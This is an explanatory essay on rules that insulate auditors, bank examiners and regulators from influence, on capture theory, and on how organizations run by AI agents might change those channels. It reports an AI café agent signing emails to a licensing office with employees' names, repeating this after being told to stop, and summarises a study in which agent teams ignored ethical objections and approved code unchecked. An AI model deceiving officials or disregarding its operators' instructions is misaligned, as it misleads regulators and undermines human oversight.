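# Rules That Insulate Overseers, and Which of Them Assume Human Channels of Influence

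## Overseers, insulation rules and organizations run by AI

An overseer is a person or body that checks an organization on someone else's behalf. An auditor checks a company's accounts for its shareholders and lenders. A bank examiner checks whether a bank is sound, for its depositors and the public that would pay for its failure. In the US federal government, inspectors general look for waste and misconduct inside their own agencies and report to both Congress and the agency head. Other people act on what overseers conclude, so the organization under review (the overseen organization) has a strong interest in the conclusion.

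A company that has overvalued its inventory must cut its reported profit if the auditor objects, and the managers' bonuses may shrink as a result. A bank with a poor rating from its examiners pays more for deposit insurance and may have to shelve a merger. An agency head can expect an unpleasant hearing in Congress if the inspector general finds that the agency wasted money on an empty building. Each of them can fix the fault or try to influence the overseer, which may well be easier.

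Legislators and professional bodies have responded with insulation rules, which are meant to stop the overseen organization from influencing its overseer. Most of these rules block one channel of influence, and five channels come up often.

| Channel | How the influence works | A typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future employment | An examiner goes easy on a bank that might later offer a job | For a year after leaving, a US bank's senior examiner may not take pay from that bank (a cooling-off period) |
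| Familiarity | Years of contact make an auditor too trusting | The lead partner on a US listed company's audit must step aside after five years (rotation) |
| Fees | The client pays the auditor and can hire another | Under the international accounting code, a firm must normally drop a listed client that has supplied over 15% of its fees for five years running |
| Budgets | An agency starves the office that inspects it | The US president's budget must show what each inspector general asked for beside what the president proposes |
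| Removal | An official who displeases the government loses the post | EU states may dismiss a member of their data protection authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post (for-cause protection) |

### The accounting profession's five threats

Accountants have a vocabulary of their own for all this, and it cuts the matter up differently. The international code of ethics for the profession, which IESBA (2025), the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, maintains, sorts threats to an accountant's judgment into five categories:

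- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the accountant.
- Self-review: the accountant has to rely on earlier work by the same person or firm, and fails to judge it properly.
- Advocacy: the accountant promotes a client's position to the point of losing objectivity.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client, or too ready to accept its work.
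- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively.

A worked case in *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, applies the categories. A manufacturer's director of accounting policy must judge whether the chief executive's plan for an emerging market complies with bribery law. Emails suggest that money has already gone to outside bank accounts in the target country, and the chief executive has promised the team large bonuses if it gets the job done, "whatever it takes". The bonuses create a self-interest threat, the director's trust in the chief executive creates a familiarity threat, and the pressure to find the "right" answer creates an intimidation threat. All three exceed an acceptable level. Self-review and advocacy threats do not, because the director did not help make the plan and nobody has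 asked the director to defend it publicly. The director works inside the company and so is not strictly an overseer, but the same five categories apply to the independence of outside auditors.

Self-interest covers future jobs and fees and, if the overseer is a public office, budgets. Familiarity corresponds to the channel of the same name. Intimidation covers removal, as well as fees and budgets when someone threatens to withdraw them. Self-review and advocacy have no channel of their own. They come from work the overseer has done for the client, such as designing the payroll system it must now audit, and they usually enter through fees, because the client paid for that work.

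The five definitions don't require a human being on the client's side, since a "client" can pressure or befriend an accountant whoever runs it. The chief executive with a bonus pool appears only in the profession's explanations of the definitions. The code also covers automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which can influence an accountant without anyone offering or threatening anything. But it puts automation bias in a separate list of biases, and the remedies it suggests are expert advice, consultation with others and training, which are much weaker than a ban on taking a job.

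### Four questions to put to a rule

Whoever drafts an insulation rule has a picture in mind of how the influence happens. Four questions bring the picture out.

1. Who exerts the influence? Usually the drafter imagines a manager or an owner, someone who knows what the overseer is about to decide and has a reason to mind.
2. What passes to the overseer? It may be a salary, a fee, friendship or a threat. It may also be nothing except information.
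3. What does the overseer want? Rules about jobs and fees suppose an overseer who wants income and security. An AI system that reviews accounts has no career to protect.
4. What cost or trace does the rule rely on? A job costs the bank a salary and leaves a payroll record, which is how anyone can enforce a cooling-off period. Where influence is free and leaves no record, such a rule has little to work with.

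A bank's executives can influence an examiner by offering a well-paid post. The offer appeals to the examiner's wish for better pay, and taking the post leaves an employment record. If an AI system ran the bank, only the source of the offer would change. The ban on taking such a post would still hold, because it binds the examiner. Other rules depend far more on who is doing the influencing.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that the ordinary duties regulators place on firms rest on a similar assumption, that the people working in a firm can foresee and control the risks of what it does. They examined UK regulation of content platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act. UK financial regulation makes the assumption explicit through its regime for senior managers, and the other systems leave it implicit. The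 assumption is less reliable when a firm uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own through email, payments and other tools, because people still set the agent's goal but it may pursue that goal in ways nobody expected.

Reed and colleagues give two reasons why a firm's responsibility for AI agents differs from its long-standing responsibility for staff, who also do unexpected things. First, an agent's choices are harder to predict than an employee's, because it does not reach them the way a person does, and its own account of its reasons is unreliable. Second, knowledge of the risks is divided between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the firm, which knows what it uses the model for. The argument is legal and does not measure how often such surprises occur, and Microsoft helped to fund the research. Reed and colleagues accept that regulators can go on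 holding firms responsible, but doubt that they can keep doing so on the ground that some human foresaw the risk. Insulation rules face much the same difficulty. A ban on managers pressuring an auditor assumes that a manager applied the pressure, but if that tendency came with a model from an outside developer, there may be no such person in the firm.

### What an AI-run organization looks like

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most management decisions, even if people own it, work in it or are legally responsible for it. This is a matter of degree, but a supermarket does not qualify just because its software reorders milk. To judge how far an organization is run by AI, one can go through its management decisions (whom to hire and dismiss, what to buy, what to charge, what to tell the authorities) and ask who made them, who could have stopped them, and whether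 anyone ever stopped one.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money, opened two small businesses in April 2026 that come fairly close. One is Andon Market, a shop in the same city. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company rented the premises for three years and put an agent named Luna in charge, with a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a profitable shop. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

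In August the shop dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning. The agent then lost the handbook from its memory, and the lateness went on. People at Andon Labs finally told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. The Next Web concludes that every decision of consequence at the shop has followed a human prompt. That is fair about the dismissal but seems too strong for the stock, the prices and the hiring, where the only prompt was the instruction to open a store.

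The other business, a café in Stockholm, is the more useful case because a café has to deal with officials. Verksamt's *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service* explains that Swedish food businesses must apply for permits and contact the authorities before they open, and that an outdoor terrace requires further steps. Andon Labs told the café's agent, Mona, to run the place at a profit, be friendly and work out the details for itself. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reports that Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, obtained the permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona drew up a task list from the lease and included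 registration as a food business among the critical items. Mona posted the job advertisements within days and later hired two baristas.

Mona's application for outdoor seating succeeded on the second attempt. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona applied through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification, and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent that version back for revision. Willison objects that the experiment takes up the time of people who never agreed to be in it, and the police officer who had to read the sketch is a good example.

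Mona's letters to the alcohol licensing office are more troubling. The agent signed emails with the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. The company told it to stop, but it did so again under a different colleague's name, PYMNTS reports. The licensing officials held a false belief about who was writing to them, which none of the five familiar channels describes. Nobody offered them a job or a fee, and nobody threatened them.

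Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said at a business conference that Sweden's labor protection authorities had also inspected the café and that it had passed, so the result comes from the company. Lichtenberg (2026), who reported the remark in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, cites no decision from the authority and does not report what the inspectors examined. It would be interesting to know whether they saw the staff messages, since Brooks found that Mona often wrote to the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

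Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but people did a great deal in them. Baristas made and served the coffee. When Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven. Andon Labs signed the leases, provided the money, set the goals and was prepared to overrule illegal or unethical decisions. It also legally employs the staff at both sites and guarantees their pay. The Swedish inspectors therefore had an ordinary employer to hold responsible, so a pass from them is weak evidence about a business with nobody responsible for it.

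The shop has made no profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue. Both businesses still only just meet the definition, because an AI system made most of the management decisions, including what to write to the authorities.

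### Teams of agents compared with single agents

Each Andon Labs business runs on several agents, with a lead agent above others that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. A larger AI-run organization would presumably have many more agents. But developers mostly train and test models one at a time, and an agent that behaves well alone might not do so in a team.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business proposal, and the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, modeled these on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market share and a better profit margin, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued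 through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks asked for software. One was a news recommender, in a setting where false stories drew more views, and the other was a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care, where treatment costs money and a missed case can be fatal. A language model graded the proposals for business value and, on a scale of 1 to 7, for ethics, measured by adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave.

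With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but much worse on ethics, scoring 2.92 points lower. Part of that gap arose because single agents more often refused the task, which earned a perfect ethics grade, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, rating it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

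The size of the gap depends on the model. It was similarly large for Claude Sonnet 4. For the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished on the business proposals (from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0-to-1 scale) and on the sepsis task (from 0.154 to 0.007), but did not shrink on the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but this offers limited reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending its colleagues emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy now.

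The causes of the gap may persist even if its size changes. Managing agents split each task into pieces, and a constraint that nobody wrote into a piece tended to be lost. An agent producing a financial projection did not consider how the plan would affect borrowers. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then dropped it from the correspondence. Reviewing agents tended to run existing tests and approve a colleague's code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In such a team, an agent assigned only to get a license quickly could mislead the licensing office even though no agent or person had decided that the organization should. None of the twelve tasks included an inspector or an auditor, so the experiments do not show how often that would happen.

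## How influence changes an overseer's decision

An organization can change what its overseer decides in three ways. Influence through incentives changes what the overseer stands to gain or lose from a decision. Influence through beliefs changes what the overseer thinks is true, without any offer or threat, as Mona's emails to the licensing office did. Influence through capacity changes what the overseer is able to examine or do. Most insulation rules deal with incentives, and the theory of influence through incentives is also the oldest of the three.

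### Incentives

That theory goes back to a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, in which a principal wants to know the truth, a supervisor may find it out, and an agent would rather keep it hidden. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to a regulated monopoly, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor and the firm as the agent. Congress can't tell whether the firm's technology is efficient, so an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one and keep the difference as profit. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. It can then show Congress the evidence or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

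Suppose disclosure would cost the firm S dollars. The firm would spend up to S to prevent it, but the overseer does not get the full value of what the firm spends. A bribe carries legal risk, an official would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price, and doing favors for an industry may offend the official's sense of public service. Laffont and Tirole represent these losses with one number, λ, where a benefit worth $1 to the overseer costs the firm $(1 + λ). Each dollar the firm spends is therefore worth k = 1/(1 + λ) dollars to the overseer. If λ is 1.5, k is 0.4.

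The most an overseer can gain by keeping quiet is kS. By keeping quiet it gives up any reward for disclosure, r, and risks a penalty, F, if someone later discovers what it hid. The chance of that discovery is p. Laffont and Tirole's own condition contains only the reward. The penalty term follows Khalil and Lawarree (2006), who derive the cost of collusion from the risk of future detection. (Once F covers the legal risk, k should no longer include it.) Honest reporting survives when

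r + pF ≥ kS

Most insulation rules lower k for one channel. For instance, a ban on taking a job with the bank makes the bank's job offers worth nothing to the examiner. The organization can still use its other channels, and it will choose the one with the highest k.

In an invented example, S is 100 and r + pF is 25, both in thousands of dollars. A dollar is worth 0.4 to the overseer if spent on future jobs, 0.3 if spent on fees and 0.1 if spent on friendship.

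| Channels closed | Best channel left | Most the overseer can gain | Honest report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jobs | 40 | No |
| Fees only | Jobs | 40 | No |
| Jobs only | Fees | 30 | No |
| Jobs and fees | Friendship | 10 | Yes |

Closing only the job channel makes influence more expensive but does not change the report. Closing only the fee channel has no effect, because the organization was going to use jobs anyway. The overseer becomes honest again only when every channel with a k above 0.25 is closed. A study could therefore find that a ban had ended job offers completely, even though the overseer might be no more honest than before.

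The table's figures apply when the organization can put the whole 100 through one channel. If jobs could absorb only 50, it could spend the other 50 on fees, and the overseer would receive 20 from the jobs and 15 from the fees, for a total of 35, which is still more than 25.

Raising p can keep reporting honest without closing any channel. Suppose the 25 is made up of a reward of 5 and a penalty of 100 that the overseer has a 20% chance of incurring. If that chance rises to 35%, the left side of the inequality becomes 40, and the overseer still reports honestly with all three channels open. The same would be true if there were a fourth channel that no legislator had thought of, as long as its k was no higher than 0.4. But p has to be the chance of discovering that the report was wrong, for example through a back-check, in which a second inspector independently repeats a sample of the overseer's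 work. The chance of discovering a payment depends on the channel, since an investigator who reads payroll records will not detect influence through friendship.

A larger reward for disclosure also helps against every channel, but the public has to pay for it. Laffont and Tirole's Congress therefore also reduces S by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. This leaves the firm less profit to protect but causes some inefficiency. Heavier punishment of the overseen organization can increase S. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) found in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that punishing a manager more severely raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. In the example, if heavier fines tripled S to 300, friendship would be worth 30 to the overseer, and closing both the job and fee channels would no longer be enough.

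#### Do organizations really switch channels?

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, reach a similar conclusion but explain more realistically why both sides keep such deals. Earlier models mostly assume that the firm and the official can enforce their bargain, but no court will enforce a bribe, and a firm that has obtained its lenient report has little reason to pay. Hiring a lenient official solves this problem because later officials can see that leniency is rewarded. The firm and the official don't need an explicit agreement, so whistleblower protection and scrutiny of meetings, which can deter bribery, would expose little. De Chiara and Schwarz show that measures against either bribes or job offers may push a firm toward the other. This result is theoretical, and the promise of a job works only if the firm cares enough about its future dealings with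 regulators.

Customs data show that people can switch to another method when one is blocked, though the evidence concerns tax avoidance. In 1990, foreign inspectors checked shipments to the Philippines from nine countries before departure, except those declared at under $5,000. Importers split their consignments or understated their value to get under the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared these imports with those from countries outside the inspection program. Avoidance through the exemption declined, but importers began routing goods through duty-exempt export processing zones, and this shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the inspected countries. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

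Switching was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. That fits the idea that a new method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. Yang also notes that earlier studies of crime usually found little or no displacement, so closing a channel is not necessarily futile. Whether it works depends on what the next channel costs, and an organization that can draft a thousand letters for a few dollars may have very cheap alternatives.

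The inequality holds whether people or AI systems run the organization, but it assumes that somebody compares the cost of a favor with S. An agent in a team like those Shen and colleagues tested might pressure an official without making that comparison. Lowering S would not restrain such an agent, but raising p would still give the overseer a reason to report honestly.

### Beliefs

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can change another's decision by choosing what information to produce, when the other is perfectly rational and knows this is happening. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to conduct, and a judge must convict or acquit. The same analysis applies to a manufacturer that designs the safety test for its own products.

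Suppose a regulator is reviewing 100 products, of which 30 are safe, though nobody yet knows which. It considers approving an unsafe product as bad as rejecting a safe one, so it approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be safe.

1. Without a test, every product is 30% likely to be safe, and the regulator rejects them all.
2. With a perfect test, the regulator approves the 30 safe products.
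3. The manufacturer instead designs a test that passes every safe product and also a fraction q of the 70 unsafe ones. A product that passes is then safe with probability 30/(30 + 70q).
4. This probability stays at or above 50% as long as 70q is no more than 30, so the manufacturer can set q as high as 3/7.
5. At that value 30 safe and 30 unsafe products pass. Each is exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves all 60.

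No test could win more than 60 approvals from this regulator, because at least half of the approved products must be safe and only 30 products are. In general, the highest possible approval rate is the share of products that are safe divided by the confidence the regulator demands, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A regulator that demanded 90% confidence would approve at most a third of the products.

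The regulator's reasoning is correct. It knows that the manufacturer designed the test to maximize approvals, and it is right that half of the products that pass are safe. But the test has not reduced the number of errors it makes. Without the test, the regulator wrongly rejected 30 safe products. Now it wrongly approves 30 unsafe ones, so all of its errors favor the manufacturer.

Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that would change what the decision is worth to the person making it, so the inequality does not apply. The regulator reports exactly what it believes, so a reward for honesty changes nothing and a penalty for concealment is never triggered. A back-check also fails if the second inspector relies on the manufacturer's test.

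#### What the result depends on

The manufacturer must commit to fixing the test's design in advance, letting the regulator know the design, and reporting the result truthfully even when it is bad. Such commitments exist. Drug companies, for example, must submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who cannot make such commitments can do no better against a rational audience, so 60% is a ceiling, but only if the regulator knows how lax the test is. A regulator who believed the test was perfect would approve whatever passed, and the manufacturer could arrange for all 100 to pass.

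To work out q, the manufacturer must also know roughly how many products are safe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes this condition in a version of the original courtroom example where an experienced judge knows how often defendants are guilty but a novice prosecutor does not. When there are only two possible states, such as guilty and innocent, it identifies the prosecutor's best strategy against the least favorable rate of guilt, so the prosecutor's ignorance of the exact rate gives the judge little protection.

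An independent check is better protection if the manufacturer does not expect it. Suppose the regulator examines the 60 products that passed, using a method that catches half of the unsafe ones and never flags a safe one. It rejects 15 of the 30 unsafe products and approves the other 45 products. But a manufacturer that expected this check could loosen its own test until 60 unsafe products passed alongside the 30 safe ones. The regulator would catch 30 of the unsafe products, each remaining product would again be 50% likely to be safe, and approvals would return to 60. A predictable check lowers the number of approvals only if it catches more than four-sevenths of the unsafe products.

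The form of the decision matters too. The lax test works because approval is all or nothing, so a product at 50% does as well as one at 100%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a politician who sets a policy anywhere on a scale and a lobbyist who can pay for a study. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how far their aims diverge, and gains nothing from a slanted one. Many overseers do make all-or-nothing decisions, though, such as whether to give a set of accounts a clean audit opinion or grant a café its permit.

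### Capacity

Kamenica and Gentzkow write that there are two ways to get a person to do something, by providing incentives or by changing beliefs. A third way to influence an overseer is to make it unable to do its work, without changing its motives or beliefs. If every visit takes twice as long, an inspectorate that can visit 50 factories a year will visit only 25, even if its inspectors are incorruptible and right about everything they see.

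In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency's chance of discovering the truth depends on its budget for investigation, so whoever controls the budget influences how much the agency can report. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, cites another method, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". US agencies must take every submission into account, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complicated material.

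An overseer that loses capacity is also easier to influence in the other two ways. A regulator that cannot afford its own tests has to rely on the manufacturer's. In the earlier example, if a budget cut reduced back-checks and p fell from 35% back to 20%, jobs and fees would both sway the decision again.

### The five familiar channels

Future employment, fees and the threat of removal all work through incentives, but a threat does so by reducing what the overseer gets for honesty. With only friendship available, the overseer in the example gains 10 from silence and 25 from honesty. If it would also lose a post worth 20 by disclosing, honesty is worth only 5. A threat also takes few resources, since an overseer who gives in never has to be dismissed. *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's (2006) review of the field, discusses models of coercive pressure as an alternative to the three-party model.

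An overseer's budget can influence its decisions in two of the three ways. A cut reduces the overseer's capacity, whether or not anyone meant it as a punishment, and the prospect of a cut acts as an incentive.

Familiarity is the hardest kind of influence to classify. Laffont and Tirole treat personal relationships as an incentive, which is partly right, because an official who is strict with a friend may lose the friendship. Kwak argues that familiarity also changes what regulators believe. In what he calls cultural capture, an industry gets the decisions it wants through shared, mostly unstated assumptions about the world, without appealing to anyone's material interest.

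According to Kwak, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. The experiments he cites suggest that group membership and status can influence people even when they are largely arbitrary. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the platoons had been put together at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was nearly random.

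His best illustration comes from 2010, when staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept a group of employees on the premises.

This differs from the persuasion that Kamenica and Gentzkow studied, in which the judge weighs evidence perfectly. Kwak's regulators give some evidence extra weight because of who presents it. Either kind of influence can leave a regulator sincerely believing that a bank's loans are sound. That regulator is hiding nothing, so penalties for concealment will not change the report.

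Cultural capture is also very difficult to demonstrate. A regulator who agrees with the banks may have been persuaded by their arguments, and there were respectable arguments for deregulation before the financial crisis. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data to separate them are hard to find. The laboratory results show that group membership and status can sway people when little is at stake, but not how much either would sway a bank examiner who has extensive loan records to consult.

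As Kwak describes them, all three mechanisms involve people in the industry whom the regulator can identify with, look up to or meet socially. A bank run by AI has fewer such people, unless it hires some to influence the regulator.

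## Future jobs and cooling-off periods

Two US rules limit how much the prospect of a future job can influence an overseer. One is the cooling-off period for senior bank examiners. The other is a criminal statute that lets former officials take almost any job but limits what they may do in it.

### What the two rules prohibit

The bank rule comes from 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), which each banking agency implements through its own regulation. The Federal Reserve's version, *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005), applies to anyone who had "continuing, broad and lead responsibility" for examining a bank during at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For one year after leaving, that person may not knowingly accept compensation as an employee, officer, director or consultant from the bank or any company that controls it. A violation can lead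 to a ban from banking of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The agency must start proceedings when it finds a violation, according to *One Year Post Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005). The Fed's chairman can waive the restriction in individual cases.

The criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, covers the whole executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* lists six bans in the statute, nearly all on representing others before the government. Former employees may never represent someone else on a specific case they worked on personally. Section 207(c) also bars senior staff from contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf, about any matter, for one year after they leave.

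Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, illustrate section 207(c) with a senior lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a law firm. For a year, the lawyer may not write to SEC staff or sit in on colleagues' meetings with them, but may coach those colleagues beforehand and discuss SEC business with members of Congress.

| Question | Senior-examiner rule | Section 207(c) |
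|---|---|---|
| Who exerts the influence? | The bank, or a company that controls it | The former official, on a new employer's behalf |
| What passes to the overseer? | Pay for one of four roles | A letter, call or visit to the old agency |
| What does the overseer want? | A better-paid job | To oblige a former colleague |
| What trace does the rule rely on? | Payroll and company records | Correspondence and records of meetings |

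Neither rule requires a human to make the job offer, but the Fed's regulation does assume that people work at the bank. An examiner counts as "senior" only if the work requires routine interaction with "officers or employees" of the bank or its affiliates. The lead examiner of an AI-run bank might exchange messages with its AI agents every day and meet its few human officers once a quarter. A literal reading of the regulation would let that examiner join the bank the day after resigning. A court might read it more broadly, but the Fed could remove the doubt by adding "or automated systems acting for the bank".

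Section 207(c) has a different weakness. It restricts what a former official says to the agency but lets the official coach the new employer on dealing with it. At a law firm, a colleague still has to turn that coaching into letters and attend the meetings. An AI agent could write the letters at almost no cost, which would make the coaching more valuable.

### Do officials respond to the prospect of a job?

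The ban in Section 207(c) applies only to employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to lobby their agency later can avoid the ban by earning slightly less than that. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for people doing this in about 22 million federal pay records from 2004 to 2021. Their abstract describes these as 22 million employees, but each record covers one person for one year. The researchers could follow about 2.85 million individuals over time.

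For each of 166 agencies, the study estimated how many people would earn each salary if the threshold did not exist, allowing for the usual crowding at the top of a pay grade. It then compared these estimates with the actual numbers on either side of the threshold. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, significantly more people than expected earned just less than the threshold. Repeating the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower produced the same pattern in only two agencies, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

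On average across the 33 agencies, 49% of the officials who would otherwise have earned just above the threshold stayed below it, as measured by the share of people missing from that pay range. The official for whom this was barely worthwhile gave up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. In the same agencies, 4.3% of all employees were ever within $5,000 below the threshold.

These estimates are sensitive to method. In July 2023, Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the share at 31% and the pay cut at $11,000. The later figures of 49% and 7.4% appear settled, since *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites the 2025 version of the paper for them. Xiao lists that paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

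The SEC provides the best evidence that the ban itself causes the crowding. Its staff were exempt until April 2014, and their salaries showed no unusual crowding below the threshold before that year but clear crowding from then on. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* shows a similar response among congressional staff, who began to keep their pay below 75% of a member's salary after a 2007 law imposed a one-year contact ban on staff who earned at least that much.

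It is harder to establish whether these officials also go easy on companies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. After the exemption ended, lawyers just above the threshold, whose job prospects the ban had reduced, brought more cases, and more contested cases, than those just below it. But the share of lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% to 94%, so the few who stayed above it had mostly passed up a chance to protect their prospects. They may have been unusually committed to enforcement anyway.

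A comparison between agencies is even weaker evidence. The 33 agencies impose about 15% fewer paperwork rules than the others, but they also have different powers and regulate better-paid industries.

#### A longer ban or better detection

The researchers then used a model to estimate how other policies would change officials' behavior and the number of people willing to work for the government.

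| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in labor supply |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the cost of leniency to the official | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe the third policy as making lenient regulators twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded. Extending the ban achieves little because a year is a small part of a career and officials can still avoid the ban by keeping their pay down, which does not help them avoid detection.

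The figure of 50% follows almost directly from an assumption about costs. Suppose leniency of amount *l* raises an official's expected future pay by *Al*. The model sets its cost at ½γ*l*², where γ reflects how likely and how painful discovery is. The official does best where the extra pay from a little more leniency equals its extra cost:

*A* = γ*l*, so *l* = *A*/γ

Doubling γ therefore halves *l*, regardless of the data. If the cost rose with the cube of leniency instead, doubling γ would reduce leniency by about 29%. The exact number deserves little weight, but either reduction is far larger than 0.5%, which fits the inequality in the previous section. The model does not include the cost to the government of doubling γ.

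### The case for letting officials move

Supporters of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, argue that the hope of a private job makes regulators better at their work. They reason that a bank facing a strict regulator will pay most for someone who knows the rules thoroughly, and that an examiner who approves everything learns little that a bank would pay for. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which aggressive SEC trial lawyers found private jobs more easily, while lenient bank regulators had trouble finding them.

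Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between government and industry enforced more strictly than those who had not. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators. In the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of a firm's share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less. They found little sign of lighter enforcement around the time of the hire. But they could observe only public enforcement, and much of what an examiner can do for a bank, such as giving it a better rating, is confidential.

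These results do not contradict the evidence from the pay threshold. People who change sectors may be more ambitious and stricter than their colleagues on average, and still be gentler with a firm they hope to join. The relevant comparison for an insulation rule is between how the same official would behave with and without the prospect of the job. The SEC evidence comes closer to that comparison, despite the problem of who remained above the threshold.

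Banning regulators from taking industry jobs altogether would also have drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that regulators may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid jobs later, and that industry benefits from their expertise. They favor a conditional restriction that would still leave skilled regulators some of those opportunities.

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies had worked in government, and that 298 of the 500 companies had at least one such person. More than a third of the 495 had joined within two years of leaving government. The count is a poor measure of capture, though, because only 128 of them stayed in the sector they had worked in as officials. The largest group, 83 people, came from the military, compared with 65 from the Federal Reserve and 13 from the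 SEC. Few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency.

### Why an AI-run organization might hire former officials

Andon Labs' agents have already hired shop staff and baristas, so an AI-run bank could presumably recruit a former examiner. Whether it would hire one depends on what former officials provide.

Companies may hire former officials for their knowledge. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former official who had left government within the previous two years, which they consider consistent with hiring officials for their knowledge. An AI system needs less of this help because it can read every published rule and enforcement order. It would still lack unwritten knowledge, such as which tests examiners tend to skip when short of time.

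A single former examiner could supply much of that. The bank's agents could record and share the examiner's answers, so the bank would keep the knowledge after the examiner left. A cooling-off period would only delay this by a year, though some of the information might be out of date by then. In *The Revolving Door's Hidden Mechanism*, Kusachi makes a related criticism of the US rule on auditors who move to their clients, arguing that it deals only with the auditor's side and ignores how the move changes what the client knows.

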